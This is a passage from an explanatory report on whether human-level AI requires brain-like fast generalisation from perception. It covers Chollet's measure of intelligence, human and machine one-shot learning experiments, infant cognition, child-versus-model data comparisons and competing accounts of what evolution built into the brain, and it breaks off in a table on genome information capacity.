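# Does human-level AI need brain-like generalisation from perception, and how should its target capabilities be chosen?

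## The argument and the terms it depends on

People can usually work out an unfamiliar game or tool by watching it and trying things. In Frostbite, a 1983 Atari video game, the player jumps between drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to an igloo and turns the floe blue, after which it is worth nothing. The player must finish the igloo and get inside before time runs out, while avoiding geese, bears and the water. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) report in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that two of them watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and, after at most twenty minutes of practice, each beat the average score of a professional games player. The trial was informal, and both players were cognitive scientists. A well-known game-playing network of the time scored less than a tenth of the professional's level after training on 924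 hours of play. Improved versions soon came close to the professional's level, again after hundreds of hours of training.

The two players had also learned more than how to score. Someone who understands Frostbite can switch at once to another goal, such as losing as fast as possible or beating a friend by only a few points. The network could not do this without retraining, and Lake and colleagues expected that even changing the colour of the objects would ruin its play.

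Researchers disagree about how much this ability matters for artificial intelligence. The question is older than the field's name: Alan Turing suspected in 1950 that it would be easier to build a child-like machine and educate it than to reproduce an adult mind directly. Today the dispute is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some researchers think that such systems cannot reach human level until they learn more as people do, and that making them larger will not help. Others expect larger training runs to supply whatever is missing. Spelled out, the first position is an argument with four premises:

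1. People generalise from perception quickly and from little experience.
2. Evolution produced this ability because it solved problems that AI must also solve.
3. Human-level AI is impossible, or much harder to reach, without it.
4. Scaling alone will not produce it.

Conclusion: analysing human abilities and their evolutionary causes should guide AI design.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) contains nearly the whole argument. Their example is a toddler with a new toy, who may handle it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or just daydream about it, and who switches between these ways of learning without help. They write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, and they propose a design based on how organisms adapt over a lifetime and over evolutionary time.

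Other people hold only some of the premises. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forcefully defends premises 1, 3 and 4 but barely discusses evolution. The essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* briefly argues towards premise 2: a teenager learns to drive in under a hundred hours, while self-driving cars have needed millions, so perhaps evolution optimised people for learning from few examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything. But he doubted that evolved knowledge explains why people learn mathematics and coding so well, since neither existed until recently.

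The conclusion needs more than premise 3. Even if the ability is indispensable, larger training runs might produce it anyway, and designers could then ignore psychology and wait. The argument includes premise 4 to address this possibility. If scaling fails, engineers might still find the ability by tinkering, without studying people. Premises 1 and 2 suggest that this would take longer, because people are a working example and the pressures that shaped them may explain what the ability is for.

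### How current systems learn

Generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from the ones a learner was trained on. It differs from breadth, which is the range of tasks a learner can do. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another forum post from 2025, illustrates the difference with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays 57 Atari games but would do badly at one it hadn't learned.

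Large language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict a large part of the text on the internet. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have been more probable. In the general form given by Dupoux and colleagues, each sample provides an input x_in and a target x_tar, and training searches for the weights θ that minimise the average error L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar), where f_θ is the model. With text, the input is the passage so far and the target is the next token. Dupoux and colleagues class this as learning by observation, and one of their criticisms is that the model cannot choose which data to look at next.

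In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. It acts, its surroundings change, it receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Frostbite network learned this way from scratch. Language models do so after pretraining, often on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

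Both methods change the weights, and both normally stop before the public uses the model. *In-context learning* leaves the weights fixed, and the trained model adapts to examples or events in its input. A user can give a model five invented words with their meanings, and it will use them correctly in the next sentence, but the words won't be available in a new conversation unless someone supplies them again. Dupoux and colleagues' claim that deployed models learn nothing is therefore true of the weights, but it doesn't settle how much a model can learn within one conversation. *Continual learning* would be lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier skills.

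The Frostbite players showed *real-time generalisation*, which means they worked out an unfamiliar situation and acted well in it as it unfolded, without a separate training phase. In-context learning might provide this ability within a session, and continual learning might provide it permanently. Lake and colleagues think that people do this by building a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change ("if I land on a white floe, the igloo grows"). They contrast this with pattern recognition, which in a game would mean choosing a move directly from how the screen looks.

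*Scaling alone* means progress from more compute, data and training tasks, with no new kind of learning algorithm. The boundary is blurred. Sutskever told Patel that companies first scaled pretraining, then reinforcement learning, and that if somebody finds a whole new way of training models, it becomes unclear whether to call the result scaling or a better use of the same resources. Premise 4 cannot be more precise than this distinction, and a later section splits it into a narrow and a wide version.

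### Three readings of human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that can do what people can do. This could mean performing all human tasks, including manual ones. It could mean doing all cognitive work, including research, law, programming, management and any other work that consists of handling information. Or it could mean learning any skill as efficiently as a person does.

A system that could do every job people do at a computer but couldn't fit a tap would satisfy the cognitive-work reading and fail the all-tasks reading. If a company listed every human task and trained a separate robot or program for each, with millions of hours of practice apiece, the collection would satisfy the all-tasks reading. It would fail the learning reading, because every new tool would require millions more hours of practice. A newly built learner that knew almost nothing but could pick up anything at a person's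 pace would satisfy the learning reading on its first day, but would satisfy the other two only after years of teaching.

People are in some ways like that last system. Sutskever told Patel that a human being is not an AGI (artificial general intelligence, the field's usual name for the goal), because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI reasoning tests, also prefers the learning reading. It calls the usual definition of AGI, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. That definition is closest to the cognitive-work reading, though it requires only most of the work and includes paid manual jobs.

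The readings overlap more than these examples suggest. People sometimes have to learn an unfamiliar task within days as part of their work. If the company's list of tasks includes this kind of learning, the collection of separately trained programs also fails to meet the all-tasks reading. How much of ordinary work consists of such learning is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement over premise 3 depends on the answer.

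### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The learning reading has its best-known formulation in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over some range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. For a single task and a fixed level of skill, the core of the formula is

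efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A *prior* is knowledge or bias that a learner has before the experience in question, whether from evolution, design or earlier training. Experience is the relevant new information the learner takes in while learning. Chollet measures both in units of information. Generalisation difficulty ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of a good solution that the training material does not provide. The full definition takes a weighted average of this over many tasks.

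Suppose that two systems each win 90 of 100 unfamiliar levels of a game, that the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, and that both start with 20 units of relevant prior knowledge. The first reaches its skill after 30 units of experience and the second after 480. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives efficiencies of 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01 and 0.5 ÷ 500 = 0.001, so the first is ten times as efficient, though their skill is equal. A third system also needs only 30 units of experience, but its designers wrote 470 units of knowledge about the game into it beforehand. It appears to learn as fast as the first, but its efficiency is 0.001, the same as the second's. If the second system's practice had already covered all 100 test levels, there would be nothing left to generalise, and its efficiency would be zero however often it won. ARC Prize is referring to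 such cases when it warns that developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" skill.

In this report, *learning efficiency* means how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for what it knew at the start. Many striking comparisons ignore that prior knowledge. The network's 924 hours of Frostbite are nearly 2,800 times the human players' twenty minutes, but this compares only experience, and the players were adults who had known about falling, chasing and building since infancy. One reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that the network was starting from scratch while the human was meeting one more in "a years-long string of problems". Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was another way of putting their own point, since machines will also have to bring rich prior knowledge to new tasks. The forum post on scaling also compares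 only experience when it discusses AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It compares the program's 60,000 years of practice with a deliberately generous 23 years for a human professional, and concludes that people learn the game over 2,500 times faster.

Separating experience from priors is even harder for a language model. Its pretraining text counts as experience when explaining how it learned English, but as a prior when explaining how it learned a new game. *Action efficiency* is much easier to count. It compares the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar environment with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test made of unfamiliar games without instructions, relies on this measure.

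In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency, while granting that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. This more modest view is enough to make efficiency worth measuring, but not to make learning the only proper way to define human-level AI.

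### Brain-like in behaviour, brain-like in method

A machine is *brain-like in behaviour* if it has the same ability as a person, however it works internally. It is *brain-like in method* if it reaches that ability using learning rules or structures like the brain's.

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr provided the standard tool for keeping these apart. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises his distinction between the computational theory of a task, the algorithm that carries it out and the hardware that implements the algorithm. For Frostbite, the computational theory defines the problem, which is to work out the goal and what each action does, given moving images and a few controls, and then reach the goal in time. The algorithm is the procedure for solving that problem. A player could build a causal model of the floes and igloo and plan with it, or could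 in principle look up good moves in an enormous table of screens. The hardware is neurons or chips.

A machine is like a person in behaviour if it solves the same problems about as well and from about as little information. It is like a person in method if it uses a similar algorithm, and the likeness may extend to the hardware. The two kinds of likeness can diverge widely. Chess engines, for example, beat every human player by examining vast numbers of positions that no human would look at.

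Critics of imitation often cite aviation. Lake and colleagues quote a well-known textbook by Russell and Norvig, which says that artificial flight succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds and learned about aerodynamics. In Marr's terms, though, aerodynamics is part of the statement of the problem and applies to both birds and aeroplanes, so someone could study birds to learn about lift without being interested in feathers. The argument's conclusion allows designers to study the brain in the same way. Asking why evolution produced an ability is mainly asking what problem the ability solved, and a designer can use the answer without copying anything in the brain. Lake and colleagues want machines to have something like an infant's grasp of objects and of other people's goals, but they accept that engineers might build this in or that networks might learn it from earlier tasks.

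### What kind of prerequisite

Premise 3 reads "impossible, or much harder to reach", and the two halves call for different evidence.

A *logical prerequisite* is part of what the goal means. For example, *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College site, states that a system without the capacity to learn might have particular capabilities, but its intelligence "would by definition be narrow". No experiment could count against this claim, because it rests on a definition that one can only accept or replace with another.

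An ability is a *practical prerequisite* for a goal if the goal is conceivable without it but would take an unattainable amount of data, computing or time. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* gives the basic reasoning. Given unlimited resources, a model that stores a skill for every task and a model that learns each task as it comes will behave alike. But the first model has to grow with the variety and complexity of the tasks, which are both great in the real world. The second can stay the same size, because it draws on the data in its input, on extra computing time or on external memory. The forum post on scaling adds that for many skills the data do not exist. Therapists almost never record their sessions, for reasons of privacy, and some factory tools appear in few videos or none. A system that needs thousands of examples cannot acquire such a skill, however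 much money is spent, unless it can apply something it learned elsewhere. Claims that an ability is a practical prerequisite can stop being true after some years, because they depend on the resources available and on what data people collect.

The weakest possibility is that the ability is only the *quickest route*. Other methods would also be practical, but imitating people would get there sooner. Lake and colleagues defend a position close to this. They call AI research that takes no inspiration from cognition "perfectly reasonable", and claim that reverse-engineering people will keep informing the field as long as people remain the best example of intelligence.

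People are also the only known example of general intelligence, so it is easy to mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement. To guard against this, Bakshi uses a necessity test, in which a property counts as a requirement only if a system without it would fail to acquire and use new competencies over some non-trivial class of domains. Sleep presumably fails this test, while learning from a handful of examples may or may not pass, depending on how strictly one reads "acquire".

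Three readings of human-level AI, two kinds of likeness and three kinds of prerequisite give eighteen versions of premise 3. They differ a great deal in strength, as four of them show:

| Human-level AI means | Brain-like in | Kind of prerequisite | What would refute premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person | behaviour | logical | Nothing; it follows from the definition |
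| All cognitive work | behaviour | practical | An affordable system that does all cognitive work but learns new things far more slowly than people |
| All cognitive work | method | practical | An affordable system that does all cognitive work with learning rules unlike the brain's, even if it learns as fast as people |
| All human tasks | method | quickest route | A different approach that gets there first |

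The advice to AI designers can rest on the quickest-route version, since a shorter path is reason enough to take it. Predictions that other approaches will fail need at least a practical prerequisite, and switching between versions does the most damage here. The forum post on scaling concludes that general intelligence "is (or at least, requires)" fast learning from a handful of fresh examples. The sentence is a definition if we read it with "is", but it can be a claim about the world if we read it with "requires". The post also puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand, and the meaning of that forecast depends on which verb we use. If AGI is defined as fast learning, the forecast would still be correct even if slow-learning software took over every office job by 2031.

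## How quickly people learn from what they perceive

Premise 1 has two parts, that people learn quickly and that they learn from perception. Most of the evidence on speed comes from experiments that measure how much people have to see of something unfamiliar before they can deal with it.

### Learning a character from one example

The best-known of these experiments uses handwriting. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) collected 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems in a dataset called Omniglot. They showed 40 people a single image of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among twenty from the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, compared with the 95% expected from guessing. The error rate was 13.5% for a standard image-recognition network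 of the time and 8.0% for a network designed for this kind of comparison.

The researchers also wrote a program that made only 3.3% errors. It treats a character as a recipe for drawing, with strokes made of short pen movements and each stroke positioned relative to earlier ones. Given an example image I₁, the program searches for recipes that could plausibly have produced it. It then chooses the candidate image I₂ that the same recipes are most likely to produce, which is the one with the highest P(I₂ | I₁). When the researchers removed its ability to build characters from several parts, errors rose to 14.0%. The program could also draw new versions of a character from a single example, and judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

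People can therefore learn a usable category from one example, but the participants were adults who had been reading and writing for years. The researchers had also trained the program and the networks on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets. Few people know 30 alphabets, so the researchers repeated the test after training on only five. The program's error rate was still about 4%, while the standard network's rose to between 22% and 24%.

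Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, added that 4.5% probably overstates human error, because participants answered fast and had no incentive to be accurate. By then one network had an error rate of 1.5%, but it was trained on four times as many character classes, most of them made by rotating the originals, and on randomly distorted images. Another leading method had an error rate of 6.0% with the extra classes, 13.7% without them and about 30% when trained on only five alphabets. By 2019, networks could match people at this task if they were first trained on far more alphabets.

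### What people bring to a new game

Earlier learning matters at least as much in video games. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of people's speed depends on it. The researchers built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, fetches a key and takes it to a door, but they told the players none of this. They then made other versions, most of them redrawn to remove one kind of visual clue, and gave each to 120 new players. The shortest solution was the same in every version.

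| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (monsters look like coins, the key like spikes or a monster) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
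| Plain blocks stand among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No visual clues about objects at all | 20 | 40 |

Specific knowledge helped. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Two broader assumptions mattered more: that anything that stands out from its background is worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any of these clues, people took eleven times as long and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, so the true average time is probably above twenty minutes.

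Most of the players' speed therefore came from what they had learned earlier in life. In Chollet's formula, they needed little experience because their priors were large. It is harder to tell from these results whether people also have a better way of learning. In a simpler game, players needed about 3,000 inputs, made in roughly a minute, while a reinforcement-learning program that started with almost no knowledge needed about 4 million. At the same rate, players who spent twenty minutes on the harder game made about 60,000 inputs, still less than a sixtieth of the program's total. But they still knew which way things fall, what arrow keys do and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and shuffled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

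Priors can also mislead. In one tiny game, thirty people steered a robot straight to a princess, which ended the game, and never found the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

None of this settles where the priors come from. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, attribute people's ability to learn from little data to priors acquired "through evolution, experience, or both". Some priors clearly depend on experience. In an example from Dupoux and colleagues, six-month-old infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces.

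### What infants expect to happen

Assumptions about objects appear within the first year. Infants cannot say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a typical experiment, an infant watches a ball roll along a platform several times, usually until the infant loses interest. The researchers then change the platform. In one test the ball rolls along the new platform as usual, and in another it rolls off the end and hangs in the air. If the infant looks longer at the hanging ball, the infant presumably expected it to fall.

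Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of this kind, covering 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Some studies were about objects and others about how people and other agents behave. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one (0.29 standard deviations, a small effect). They also looked about 1.7 seconds longer at an ordinary event that was only visually new.

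The pooled data count against sceptics' long-held suspicion that infants respond only to visual novelty. Showing infants the first scene until they lost interest strengthened their response to new sights but not to unexpected events, and only their response to unexpected events varied with age. The evidence on publication bias was mixed, so the true effect may be even smaller. Paulus (2022) argues that psychologists should give up the violation-of-expectation method. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, instead looked for signs of surprise in the pupils of 21 infants across four kinds of event, and found no clear general response.

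Having a prior expectation is different from learning quickly, but Stahl and Feigenson (2015) connected the two in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*. They showed 110 eleven-month-olds either a toy that seemed to break a physical rule or a nearly identical event that broke none. Infants who had seen the rule broken learned more about the toy afterwards and explored it more. They also seemed to choose relevant tests. According to Smithsonian Magazine, infants banged a toy car that had appeared to pass through a wall, and dropped one that had appeared to roll across a gap without falling. If that interpretation is right, infants use what they know to decide what to find out next, and one surprising event is enough to prompt this.

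### One-example learning in recent models

In 2015, people were clearly better than neural networks at learning a visual category from one example. The difference is now much smaller, because large models can learn categories in context, from a few images and some instructions.

*KamonBench* (2026) includes a direct comparison of people and AI models, using Japanese family crests. A crest combines a basic motif with possible modifications and arrangements, such as three copies in a stack. Thirty-two people, most of whom knew nothing about such crests, read a short tutorial and analysed ten of them, which took about ten minutes. GPT 5.4 did the same task and made three errors. Nine people made fewer errors, five made the same number and eighteen made more. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten errors, and nobody made more. The models may have seen crests in training, whereas most of the people apparently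 had not seen any before. On a harder task, the models were given five examples and then wrote full descriptions of twenty crests in Japanese. GPT got one right and Claude got none.

Models have also applied new concepts more loosely than people do. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave objects invented names and then altered the pictures step by step. Thirty people and five models rated, from 1 to 7, whether the name could still apply. The same kinds of change lowered both people's and models' ratings, especially missing parts and distorted shapes. But by the tenth step, people's average ratings for those changes had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings stayed between 4 and 6. All five models were small or have since been overtaken (the two commercial ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so this gap may have narrowed.

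Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tested whether newer models could work out which concept a picture illustrates. A single picture of a striped, woolly, cat-shaped creature could illustrate its shape, its texture or its pattern. The models also saw a few pictures that did not show the concept, so they could find the answer by elimination. When the instructions said that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.89 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. Without this hint they scored 0.71 and 0.75. On photographs of newly described species they averaged about 0.86 and 0.85 with no hint, and about 0.76 when the other animals came from the same genus. The study compared models only with one another, so the scores do not show how far ahead people would be. The effect of the hint resembles Dubey's result, in that a learner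 gets much more out of a few examples if it already knows which features are likely to matter.

Video generators have also shown this kind of learning. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) describes a deliberately complicated colour transformation, which the model Omni 1.1 carried out with substantially less error after one worked example and less again after several. Premise 1 is still true of people, but learning quickly from a few pictures no longer sharply distinguishes them from machines. Acting in an unfamiliar environment is a harder test.

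### Learning without sight or hearing

Almost all of these experiments rely on sight, but people blind from early life reach full adult intelligence without it. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, a post Isaac Newton had held, and his lectures included optics.

Blind children learn even visual words. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, in *Language and Experience* (1985), describe a blind girl who took "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When they told her that she could touch a table but not look at it, she only tapped it. When they said she could look, she felt it all over.

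Blind adults also know a good deal about how things appear. Kim, Elli and Bedny, in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), asked twenty people who had been blind from birth about the size, shape, skin texture and colour of animals. Their answers mostly matched those of sighted people, except about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these to put into words, so if blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to know colour best. The researchers concluded that blind people infer much of what they know about appearance from other knowledge, such as what kind of animal something is, so they were generalising well about things they had never perceived.

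Deafblind people provide a stronger test. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan spelled words into her hand for about a month before Keller connected the letters for "water" with the water running over her other hand. By Sullivan's account, Keller learned thirty more words within a few hours. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Laura Bridgman had learned English by touch half a century before Keller did, although an illness at two had left her with almost no sight, hearing, smell or taste.

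These cases rule out dependence on any one sense. They also suggest that, after the first year or two, a person can do without both sight and hearing. They are weaker evidence about the first two years, when Keller and Bridgman could still see and hear. The evidence from people born without sight or hearing is hard to interpret, because the causes, such as rubella during pregnancy, often also damage the brain, and skilled teaching has been rare.

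Nobody has grown up without touch, movement and the sensations of their own body. Keller learned by handling things while another person responded to what she did. Human intelligence may therefore depend on some sensory and bodily contact with the world, even if it does not much matter which senses provide it. "Perception" in Premise 1 is best read broadly, to include touch, movement and bodily sensation.

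### A child's data and a model's

People who call human learning efficient often point out that a child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears, use an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 8 to 28 million by a child's fourth birthday. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3, an openly available model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual rough rate of three words to four tokens, this is 27 trillion words, or about 1 million to 3.5 million times as many as the four-year-old has heard. The leading American companies generally do not publish figures for their newest models.

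Yann LeCun, one of Dupoux's co-authors, has long objected that such comparisons leave out what the child sees. Kristin Koch and colleagues, in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), extrapolated from recordings of guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 million bytes a second for two eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, so the child's eyes have sent about 144 trillion bytes. Qwen3's training text, at roughly four bytes per token, also comes to about 144 trillion bytes. The exact match is an accident of rounding, but counting visual input does remove the gap of a million or more.

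Comparing hours of input gives a third answer. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model that learns by predicting video, on more than a million hours of footage, about sixty times as many hours as the child has been awake.

| Unit | Child aged four | Model | Model's data relative to the child's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 8–28 million | 27 trillion (Qwen3) | 1–3.4 million times |
| Bytes, from sight or text | 144 trillion | 144 trillion (Qwen3) | about equal |
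| Hours of visual input | 16,000 | over 1 million (V-JEPA 2) | about 60 times |

The answer depends so heavily on the unit because none of these units measures useful information. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, and each moment resembles the one before, so most of the visual bytes are redundant. Text is much denser, since people mostly write down what they think is worth saying, but little of what Qwen3 read would help a four-year-old. The answer also depends on where the information is measured. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimate that people's behaviour, from typing to playing video games, reflects only about 10 bits of information a second. If a child's learning were limited to the same rate, which is far from certain, four years would come to 72 million bytes, and the model's text would again be two million times larger. Under Chollet's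 definition, only relevant information that the learner did not already have counts, and nobody knows how to measure this for a child or a language model.

Blind children receive no visual data, yet they learn their language from roughly as many words as sighted children hear. This makes it unlikely that the volume of visual data explains how children learn from so little language. It does not show that words are enough, because blind children get other information through hearing and touch. Researchers have begun to compare children and networks more directly by training a network on recordings of what one child saw and heard.

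## What evolution built into the brain

A network trained on one child's recordings starts without what evolution gave the child. If it still learns what the child learned, evolution need not have supplied that knowledge, but if it fails, it may lack something inborn. According to Premise 2, people's quick generalisation comes from this inheritance and from problems that AI shares. Designers can act on this only if they know roughly what evolution produced. The main candidates are a large set of specialised modules, a single general learning algorithm, and a general learner with an elaborate inborn system of rewards.

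### Many specialised modules

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby describe the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". Each program handles one problem that recurred during human evolution, such as recognising faces, finding food or watching for predators, and particular cues in the environment activate it. On this view, natural selection produced most of the mind's design, and learning mainly adjusts the programs and supplies them with data. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay by Jacob Cannell, quotes their phrase and argues against this view.

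A reader who replied to Cannell's essay listed the main evidence for built-in specialisation. Specialised brain regions are in mostly the same places across people and even across species. Damage to one region can cause a narrow disability, such as being unable to recognise faces. The young of various mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born.

It is less obvious how a brain made of many specialised programs would cope with something new, like the game Frostbite. In one version of the account, the brain has far more modules than it strictly needs and could connect them in many different ways. Much of the search for good combinations would happen during a person's life or through culture. Similarly, a single-celled organism makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment, which takes a lot of resources but lets it survive in many. Having surplus modules would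 help to explain why people sometimes manage surprisingly well after losing half their brain.

If this is right, AI designers should collect many good tools and find a simple way to combine them, rather than expect any single discovery to provide human-like generalisation. Premise 2 also splits into many separate claims, one for each module. An AI system may well need something like human object recognition, but it has no obvious use for a mate-choice module.

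### One general learning algorithm

Cannell himself takes almost the opposite view, that people are born with learning and reward machinery, a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits, and learn everything else, including how to plan and use language. His "universal learning machine" starts with a prior over possible internal programs, a utility function that scores outcomes, and a learning algorithm. As sensations arrive, it keeps revising its program in favour of versions with higher expected scores.

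The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people navigate by echoes, which they process partly in cortex that normally handles vision. These cases also weaken the argument that consistent brain regions show inborn specialisation. Nerves carry the same kind of input to the same places in nearly everyone, so similar specialisations would appear even if the whole cortex used one algorithm. Complex behaviour at birth is harder to explain this way, and Cannell has to attribute it to the small set of inborn circuits.

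A general algorithm would also be easy for evolution to scale up. The main visual area of the human cortex contains about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think it needs more genetic instructions than a smaller area, because it repeats one pattern many times. People may therefore be cleverer than other primates mainly because they have more of the same cortex, along with a culture to learn from.

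A designer who accepts this should look for an equally good learning algorithm and run it at large scale. Premise 2 still holds, but it offers little guidance. Animals meet situations that evolution didn't specifically prepare them for, and AI systems meet situations their developers didn't foresee, so both benefit from being general learners. The details of our ancestors' lives would then hardly matter to engineers.

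### A general learner with an inborn teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, agrees that most of the brain learns from scratch, but he thinks evolution put a great deal of design into the part that directs the learning. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026) proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, does nothing useful until it has learned something. Byrnes calls this the *learning subsystem*. The rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*, which works from birth, has its own simple senses and reflexes, and produces the signals that train the learning subsystem.

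These signals differ between species. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, argues in Asterisk magazine that this is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social deception, even though their learning subsystems are built in much the same way.

Evolution could not have built in a reward for impressing a podcast audience, because podcasts did not exist when the brain evolved. In Patel's 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone used the example of a spider to explain Byrnes's account of how innate reactions become linked to learned concepts. A circuit in the steering subsystem detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body and triggers a flinch. Elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala, a group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever the learning subsystem was representing just before it. Because these neurons receive learned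 concepts as input, they can learn to respond to the word "spider", which the flinch circuit cannot recognise. Hearing that there is a spider on your back then produces some of the same reaction as seeing one. Byrnes calls such predictors "Thought Assessors" and suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them.

Some evidence from animals is consistent with evolution having built specialised circuitry into the brain. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution put most of its detailed design there. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches its memory of an older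 bird's song, but the same circuits suppress these error signals when it sings to a mate.

So animals do have many training signals, and they compute some of them from what they have learned. This evidence falls far short of showing that people have Thought Assessors, and Marblestone says that the details of the theory are far from validated. Evidence from newborns is also difficult to interpret. Byrnes notes that psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns really copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. By three months, an infant has also had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

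For AI designers, the lesson would be to copy the training signals. Marblestone thinks the field has largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but has neglected what it trains networks to do. It favours simple objectives such as predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have given different brain regions different training signals at different ages. This account gives premise 2 the most content, because each inborn reward reflects something that helped our ancestors to learn. It also suggests leaving out rewards that would help very few learners, such as a beaver's possible liking for sticks, and keeping those that might help almost any learner, such as a reward for exploration.

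### How much the genome can hold

The size of the genome limits all three accounts. Human DNA contains about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. This has to cover the whole body, not just the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The table shows how much information it would take to specify each synapse individually.

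| What the genome would have to specify | Information needed | Multiple of the whole genome |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per synapse (weak or strong) | 12.5 terabytes | about 17,000 |
| One byte per synapse (256 possible strengths) | 100 terabytes | about 133,000 |
| Which of 100 billion neurons each synapse leads to (37 bits) | about 460 terabytes | about 620,000 |

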